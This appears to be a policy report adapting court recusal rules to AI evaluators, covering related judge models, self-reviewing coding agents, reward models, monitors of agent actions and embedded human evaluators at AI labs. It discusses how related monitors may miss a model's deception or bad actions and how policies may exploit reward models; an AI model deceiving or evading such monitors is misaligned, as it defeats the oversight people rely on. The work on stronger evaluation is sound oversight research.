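Suppose the developer will release a model only if it behaves deceptively in no more than 2% of sessions, and the related judge finds deception in 1.5%. If tests show that the judge could be missing deception in up to another 0.3% of sessions, the total is 1.8% and the model passes. If the judge could be missing up to 0.8%, the total is 2.3%, and an unrelated evaluator has to assess the model.

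Anthropic could keep Mythos 5's review of the draft safety report as a comment. The model's access to internal discussions may help it find omissions that an outsider would miss. But Anthropic shouldn't present the model's general approval as independent confirmation that the report is complete.

### An agent that reviews its own code

A coding agent that writes a patch and approves it in the same conversation breaks two of the automatic rules, because the reviewer shares both the author's conversation and its weights. If a copy of the agent reviews the patch in a new conversation, it still has the same weights. The copy may look for faults but may not give final approval for adding the patch to a live product.

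A sibling model that passed the test for monitors could approve the patch. The test should use patches that the agent wrote during realistic work. Stored patches from other models made Khullar's self-monitors look more reliable than they were, and nobody knows whether they also inflate test results for siblings, to a lesser degree.

*Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested whether a second model could correct the errors a judge made under the influence of misleading cues, such as false claims of authority. An auditor from the judge's own family recovered only a fraction of the lost accuracy, which is another reason not to assume that a related auditor is enough. But the best auditor from outside the family depended on the kind of cue, so picking an outside model at random doesn't guarantee a good review.

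None of this applies to an agent that corrects a spelling mistake in a private draft. Developers who classify every edit as risky will have too many reviews to do and may approve patches without reading them.

### A reward model

A developer may build a reward model from the same base as the policy, use it throughout training, and use its scores to choose which of several saved versions to test further. The exemption ends when the developer uses the scores to certify a model, either by choosing which version customers get or by citing the scores in a report as proof of quality.

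Another evaluator then has to assess the finished policy. The presumption applies to a sibling of the reward model if it shares a base with the policy. Even if the sibling's average lift is small, it may accept answers that the policy learned to write during training. The clearance test should therefore use answers from the finished policy, and people should read a sample of those that both the reward model and its sibling scored highly.

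Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make models exploit their reward sooner, though they haven't tested this. If they are right, the exemption for related reward models may need to be narrower, particularly when a policy scores its own answers.

### Never use a relative

Developers could adopt a much simpler rule that a judge must always come from another family. *Beyond Leaderboards* recommends this when comparing companies' models. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports on a multilingual testing exercise that used a separate judge model to avoid bias towards the same family and checked the judge's verdicts against human ones.

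The rule takes little effort to apply and prevents evaluators from choosing whichever statistics suit them. It is probably the best default for public comparisons between companies, where several capable judges are available.

A rule against using related evaluators is harder to follow than it looks. *Beyond Leaderboards* acknowledges that its chatbot test used a judge from the same family as one of the compared models. Anthropic's *強力な実証的評価を作成する*, a Japanese version of its guide for developers, says it is generally best practice to use a different model for grading. Its sample code uses Claude Sonnet 4 to grade Claude Opus 4, so a model from the same family apparently counts as different.

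The rule also removes some fair evaluators and misses some biased ones. It would disqualify a Qwen judge that had shown no lift on a task, but would let GPT-4o grade a Mistral model trained on 30,000 of GPT-4o's answers. In Li's experiments, training on a judge's answers produced far more bias than belonging to the same family. An outside judge may also be inaccurate. In *Chain-of-Models*, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy was only 50.5% when the prompts contained misleading appeals to authority.

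### Use whatever agrees with people

*Can I use the same model for both the main task* (2025), on the engineer Hamel Husain's website hamel.dev, takes nearly the opposite position. It advises that using one model both to do a task and to judge the results is usually fine, and that the important test is whether the judge agrees with human labels on examples kept aside for testing. It recommends that developers measure the share of good answers the judge accepts and the share of bad answers it rejects, and try another model if the results are poor.

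The advice makes sense for the narrow yes-or-no judgments it covers, such as whether a support agent should have passed a customer to a human. If every answer comes from the developer's own product, leniency towards that product will show up as bad answers that the judge accepts, and the developer doesn't need to know whether kinship caused the leniency. NAAIMES supports part of this approach by recommending that evaluators validate automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample, though it also tells them to check the grader for bias.

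When a judge compares several models, high overall agreement with human labels can hide a bias toward its relative. Suppose people label 500 answers as bad, of which 50 come from the judge's relative. The judge wrongly accepts 15 of its relative's 50 bad answers, or 30%, and 45 of the other 450, or 10%. It correctly rejects 440 of the 500, or 88%, even though it is three times as likely to accept a bad answer from its relative as one from another model.

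Reporting the results separately for each model would expose the problem. The proposed test for relatives does something similar. Human labels are a better standard for that test than outside judges when people can grade the work reliably, but on difficult or subjective tasks they often can't, as the disagreements among Awuni's human graders showed.

Husain's standard is better for a company looking for faults in its own product, and the proposed criteria still allow a related judge for that purpose. The ban on related judges is better for a public ranking if good outside judges are available. The proposed criteria are most useful when outside judges lack the skill or access needed, as often happens before a release. They take more work than either alternative because they require lineage records and a large test, so a small company that already has a capable, unrelated judge should normally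 use that judge and skip the test.

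## Disclosure, rulings and replacement evaluators

The developer usually picks the evaluator, holds the records of how the evaluator is related to the judged model, and hopes for a good verdict. The procedure for applying the criteria therefore shouldn't depend on the developer's goodwill. Like the criteria, the procedure proposed here is original to this report, though most of its steps are borrowed from the courts.

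### Disclosing the lineage

Section 455(c) of Title 28 of the U.S. Code requires judges to keep themselves informed about their own finances. An AI evaluator can't investigate its own origins, so whoever uses it should find out how it is related to the judged model and publish the answer. A leaderboard should do this before judging starts, so that entrants can object before they know who won.

The record should name the exact version of both models and answer five questions:

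- Do the two models share weights, a base model or a series?
- Did the evaluator, or a relative of it, write any of the judged model's training data?
- Did the evaluator score the judged model's attempts during training?
- Will the verdict affect whether the developer changes or replaces the evaluator?
- Did the evaluator read the work in a new conversation, and with what instructions?

A general description of training data is not sufficient disclosure. A reader can't tell from Anthropic's phrase "synthetic data generated by other models" whether those models included Mythos 5, which judged Mythos 5.1.

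A plain yes or no to these questions reveals very little about the training methods that developers will say are trade secrets, and an outsider bound to confidentiality can check the records behind the answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a precedent. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR had the right to say so and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A lineage record could likewise show that the evaluator wrote some of the training data and that the developer is withholding the amount.

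Someone who rents a closed model as a judge may be unable to learn its lineage, and can honestly answer "unknown" after asking the vendor and running whatever lineage tests are possible. A developer that made both models can't honestly give that answer, because it could have checked. If it answers "unknown" anyway, the procedure should assume the models are related, so that bad record-keeping doesn't become a way to pass.

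### Who should rule on a challenge

In US federal courts, the judge whose impartiality is in question normally decides whether to withdraw. Defenders say that the judge knows the facts best and that sending every challenge to a colleague would slow cases down. Critics answer that the judge is then ruling on his own impartiality when there is most reason to doubt it.

Critics of letting judges rule on their own disqualification often cite *Laird v. Tatum*, a 1972 Supreme Court case about the US Army's surveillance of civilians. Justice Rehnquist had defended the government's position before Congress while working at the Justice Department. He then voted with a five-to-four majority to throw out the lawsuit, and when the losing side asked him to withdraw, he wrote a memorandum explaining why he didn't have to. His reasons may have been good, but he was the wrong person to assess them. The critics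 have the stronger argument, especially given how highly the judges in Rachlinski's survey rated their own impartiality.

Some states have changed the practice. In Texas, a challenged judge must either withdraw or refer the request to a regional presiding judge, who rules on it or assigns someone else to do so.

There is no point in asking an AI evaluator whether it is biased. Li and colleagues' judges favoured their own student models without being able to recognise them, so they could hardly have reported the bias. The developer has more at stake than most court judges whose impartiality is challenged, because it sells the model. Ruling on ties on the automatic disqualification list takes little judgement once the record is accurate. It is harder to decide whether the record is complete and whether a closely related evaluator has passed its test.

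A committee of the developer's board could make those rulings quickly and see confidential records. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes something similar. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests. It can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. Using a board committee is better than leaving the decision to the team that wants to release the model, but this committee still belongs to the foundation behind OpenAI.

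The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a more independent body, a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from the AI companies that opt in, and assign the auditors itself. The proposal concerns human auditors, but the same body could rule on challenges to AI evaluators and choose replacements. AI evaluation would then work more like Olympic ski jumping, where the international federation picks the judges.

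No such clearinghouse exists yet. Until one does, the most practical choice for a release assessment is an outside evaluator that already has access to the company. A leaderboard's operator can rule on challenges if none of its own models are in the contest. Whoever rules should also not depend on the developer for pay. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators inside Anthropic. Anthropic rightly says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026).

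### When people may waive an objection

In federal court, the parties can't agree to keep a judge who has one of the listed ties. Section 455(e) lets them waive an objection only if it arises solely under the general test and the judge has fully disclosed the basis for it on the record. The ban on waiving listed ties protects lawyers who wouldn't dare refuse a waiver because they expect to appear before the same judge again. A small company on a leaderboard run by a large one could also be afraid to refuse.

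Parties should therefore not be able to waive the automatic grounds for disqualifying an evaluator. They could be allowed to waive the presumption against sibling models and others from the same series, once the full lineage record has been published. This is more lenient than the statute, which doesn't let parties waive close family ties, but the evidence of bias among sibling models is also more mixed.

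A waiver makes sense only if everyone who relies on the verdict can agree to it, and it is often unclear who could consent. The parties to a court case can speak for themselves, but a safety report affects millions of people who have no way to consent. A publisher choosing a model to summarise its own archive could accept a related judge after reading the record. On a public leaderboard, the agreement of all the entrants would not be enough, because the readers also rely on the verdict and can't consent.

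Section 455(f) also lets a judge stay on a case by giving up a financial interest in a party. This applies if, after spending substantial time on the case, he discovers that he or his household has the interest, and if the outcome could not substantially affect it. A developer can't remove a model's ancestry, but it can remove one tie on the automatic list. If it planned to retire the evaluator after a good result for the successor, it can instead commit in writing, before the evaluation begins, to a fixed retirement date.

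### Tactical challenges and the duty to sit

Federal courts used to hold that a judge's duty to hear a case when there is no good reason to withdraw is as strong as the duty to withdraw when there is one. Rehnquist relied on this "duty to sit" in *Laird* and added that nobody can replace a Supreme Court justice who steps aside. When Congress rewrote section 455 in 1974, it meant to stop judges from resolving close questions in favour of staying on the case, but they still shouldn't withdraw merely because somebody complains.

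In *In re Allied-Signal* (1989), the federal appeals court for New England and Puerto Rico explained why mere suspicion is not enough to disqualify a judge. Some defendants in an enormous group of lawsuits over a San Juan hotel fire wanted the trial judge to withdraw because of a family tie between his law clerks and the plaintiffs' lawyers. Judge Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote the opinion refusing to remove him. Breyer reasoned that if suspicion were enough, parties could easily get rid of a judge they disliked and try for a better one. He also thought that a well-informed observer worries less about a tie the more common and harder to avoid it is.

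Breyer's second point supports leaving an evaluator in place when all it shares with the judged model is ordinary web text, because every replacement would share it too. His first point applies wherever a challenge could delay a rival's release or remove a strict judge. Three rules would discourage this:

1. The challenger must name the tie and explain how it could change the verdict, as in the two steps of Australia's *Ebner* case.
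2. The challenger must object before the verdict, or promptly after learning of the tie. Nobody should be able to keep an objection in reserve in case the result is bad.
3. A judge model keeps working while the challenge is pending, and its verdicts stay provisional. A monitor that approves risky actions has to hand over that power at once, because nobody can take back a deleted database.

Disqualifying a related evaluator does harm when the replacement is worse. Suppose a monitor misses 14% of a related model's bad actions, 4 points more than it misses for other agents, and the only outside monitor available misses 25%. Out of 200 bad actions by the related model, the first monitor would miss 28 and the outside one 50, so switching monitors to remove the 4-point bias would let 22 more bad actions through.

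If the developer's safety plan allows only 12%, neither monitor is good enough to approve actions alone. Both can still raise alarms, and people can approve the risky actions. If there are too many for people to check, the developer can bar the agent from taking them until a better monitor is available.

### When only a relative can judge

Sometimes every possible judge has the same disqualifying tie. In the late 1970s, Congress blocked or cut pay rises for federal judges four years in a row. Thirteen of the judges sued, arguing that the Constitution forbids Congress to reduce a sitting judge's pay. Any federal judge who heard the case, including every member of the Supreme Court, would have been ruling on their own salary.

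The Supreme Court decided the case anyway, in *United States v. Will* (1980). It relied on the rule of necessity, under which a disqualified judge may sit if otherwise nobody could hear the case. The Court traced the rule back to 1430, when the Chancellor of Oxford judged his own dispute because there was no way to appoint anyone else. It held that section 455 had not abolished the rule. The judges won their claim for two of the four years.

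A developer might say that only its own model is able to assess a new release, or that only its own model has permission to read the evidence. The claim about ability can be true, and it can be tested. The claim about permission is weaker because the developer grants the permission and so created the shortage of evaluators itself, whereas nobody on the Court in *Will* had created the shortage of impartial judges.

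Developers can give outsiders access to confidential evidence when they choose to. Transluce's staff are to read OpenAI models' raw chains of thought and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. A developer can also run another company's open-weight model on its own machines, so that the evidence stays in-house. Confidentiality is then no reason to use a related model as the evaluator, and the only remaining question is whether the open-weight model is good enough.

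The rule of necessity should therefore apply only if the developer shows that it tested outside models, including open-weight ones, and that they failed at the task. It should then meet these conditions:

- It uses the most distantly related evaluator that can do the work. A capable sibling is preferable to a copy.
- The evaluator reads the work in a new conversation, without the author's name.
- People check a random sample of what the evaluator cleared.
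- The published verdict states that a related evaluator gave it out of necessity, and the developer keeps the transcripts so that an outside model can judge them later.

A simple rule gives the size of the human sample. If people read n randomly chosen transcripts that the evaluator cleared and find no problem in any of them, then with 95% confidence:

rate of missed problems < about 3 / n

In the earlier release example, the limit was deception in 2% of sessions and the related judge found it in 1.5%, so the judge could have missed deception in another 0.5% without the model exceeding the limit. To check that the judge missed no more than that, people would have to read about 600 of the transcripts it cleared and find no deception. This would take one reader several weeks at 30 transcripts a day, which is reasonable for a company releasing a major model. The calculation assumes that readers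 notice deception when they see it.

### What reduces the bias, and by how much

A replacement evaluator isn't always necessary, because some remedies change how the evaluator works. Researchers have measured several:

| Remedy | Measured effect | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Judge in a new conversation | GPT-5's AUROC on its own patches was 0.99, against 0.89 in the same reply | Errors that both models share |
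| Hide the author's name | Avoids a label effect of about 0.4 points on a scale of 1 to 7 | Familiar style |
| Rewrite the answers to remove style | Preference leakage fell from 17.5% to 9.0% | About half the bias |
| Adjust scores using examples with human verdicts | Lopsided errors fell from 17.8 to 7.3 | Bias on tasks unlike the examples |
| Tell the judge to be impartial | Lopsided errors went from 17.8 to 18.3 | All of it |
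| Use judges from other families | Avoids an average lift of 6.7 points | Errors that all the judges share |

The first result comes from Khullar and colleagues, the second from Chae and colleagues, the next three from Li and colleagues and the last from Awuni and colleagues. The studies used different tasks and measures, so their results can't be used to rank the remedies. But starting a new conversation and hiding names are easy enough to do routinely, even with an unrelated evaluator.

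A developer could still pick a lenient outside model, and the advantage could be large. Suppose ten outside judges are equally accurate, but their leniency varies around the average with a standard deviation of 2 points. If a developer tries all ten and keeps the most lenient, its choice will average about 1.54 × 2 ≈ 3 points more lenient than a typical judge. This is almost half the lift that Awuni and colleagues found among related models. The developer should commit to a judge before seeing any results, or let someone else draw one at random from a list of qualified models.

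### How many judges a panel is worth

Averaging the scores of several judges helps because their mistakes partly cancel out. They cancel less if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The average of n judges then has this variance:

variance = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

A panel of m fully independent judges would have variance σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

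effective panel size = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are worth 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5 independent judges.

| Judges on the panel | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 3.3 | 1.7 |

At a correlation of 0.6, a panel of any size is worth no more than 1.7 independent judges. Running the same model five times is worse, because the runs share nearly all their misconceptions.

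Adding a human referee to the five judges may help much more. If the referee's errors are as large as the judges' but independent of them, the best weighting gives the human score about 40% of the weight and raises the panel's value from 1.5 to about 2.5 independent judges. If the human has only one equal vote among six, the panel is equivalent to 2.0 independent judges. Either way, the referee adds more than an unlimited number of similar models would.

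The formula requires the correlation between the judges' errors, not between their scores, so somebody has to compare the scores with known answers or careful human verdicts. It also covers only random error. If all five judges overrate long answers by one point, their average will also be one point too high, and adding more judges with the same bias won't help.

A mixed panel can include a relative of each candidate, in the hope that their preferences cancel. Awuni and colleagues' figures suggest that some of the bias would remain. On their panel of four, the Gemma judge's lift of 8.4 points raised Gemma's average 2.1 points above what the other three judges gave it, while the Llama judge's lift of 3.4 points raised Llama's by 0.9. This left Gemma with an advantage of more than a point over Llama, about the typical gap between neighbours near the top of AlpacaEval 2.0.

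For a public ranking, a small panel of unrelated models, with human referees for close results, is better than a large panel of related models. The referees can grade only the cases where the judges disagree, plus a random sample of the rest to catch mistakes that the judges share.

### Reopening past verdicts

Sometimes people discover undisclosed ties only after the verdict. The leading American case is *Liljeberg v. Health Services Acquisition Corp.* (1988). John Liljeberg and Health Services both claimed to own a corporation that had approval to build a hospital near New Orleans, and a federal judge ruled for Liljeberg. The judge was also a trustee of Loyola University, which was negotiating to sell Liljeberg land for the hospital. That deal depended largely on Liljeberg winning the case. The judge had been at board meetings where the trustees discussed the deal, but said he had forgotten.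 Health Services found out only after it had lost its appeal.

The Supreme Court set aside the judgment by five votes to four. The majority held that the judge's failure to remember didn't matter under the general test, because a reasonable observer would still have doubted his impartiality. It said that, to decide whether a breach requires a new trial, courts should weigh the risk of injustice to the parties, the risk that letting the result stand will cause injustice in other cases, and the risk to public confidence.

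These considerations apply fairly well to AI evaluations, but the threshold for reopening can be lower because reopening an evaluation takes much less work than holding a new trial. If the developer kept the transcripts, a new judge model can rescore them without anyone repeating the tests.

If an undisclosed tie was on the automatic list, the developer should have the work judged again whenever anyone still relies on the verdict. If the tie only raises a presumption, the developer should first test the evaluator for bias. If the upper limit of that bias couldn't have changed the result, publishing a correction is enough. An old score for a model that nobody uses any more can stay, with a note.

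A developer can reopen a verdict without withdrawing the model. A release that would still pass by a wide margin can continue while a new evaluator checks the transcripts. If the original margin was narrow and the risk is serious, the developer should restrict the model until the new verdict arrives. Whoever discovers an undisclosed tie should also check the evaluator's other verdicts, since the same omission may have affected them. If any of those verdicts skewed a training run, rescoring won't correct the resulting model.

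### The rules for human evaluators

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies began letting outside evaluators work in their offices, and a debate followed about how independent those evaluators are. The rules the companies adopted partly overlap with this procedure.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with more than 100 signatories. It says evaluating organisations should have full editorial control. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on the findings. The letter also says evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest and get the same access as highly privileged employees. None of its five conditions concerns the AI models that evaluators use or where those models come from.

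The letter cites a more detailed standard, AEF-1, as an example of how to apply such conditions. Its critics think it is too weak. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes a checklist question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the company last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman says that in METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the recorded answer was still no. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

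This loophole would be even larger for AI evaluators. A teacher model has already written its student's training data, and a reward model finished its work before the release, so a question about current ties would miss almost every relation on the automatic list.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 bars the assessed company from controlling an evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so, although it requires disclosure of a competitor's shares. His example is Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI and took an investment from Anthropic in 2025. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The objection still applies to models, since a judge from a rival's family could be unfairly harsh, and a rule that covers only favouritism towards relatives wouldn't prevent this. One of the policies Bak-Coleman prefers, from two American heart associations,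 lets an expert with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote. The proposed criteria treat a disqualified evaluator in much the same way.

METR's conflict policy is closer to section 455(a). Its test, quoted by Bak-Coleman (2026) in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that, under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Disclosing these ties lets readers judge them but doesn't weaken them.

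Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. It says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto the six-person team's conclusions. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

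In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its protocols include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the access is narrower than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

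The assessors did win some useful rights. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will report which access requests the company refused. But OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's terms let it use some of its own tools but don't state which AI models those tools run on.

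That omission matters because human evaluators can't read everything either. Suppose an evaluator with no shares in Anthropic and no friends there asks Claude to pick out the 50 most worrying of 4,100 Claude transcripts. If Claude overlooks a kind of deception, the evaluator may never see an example of it, and the report will still look independent. The existing disclosure forms could cover this by also asking which AI models helped to find, sort or score the evidence, and how they are related to the model under review.
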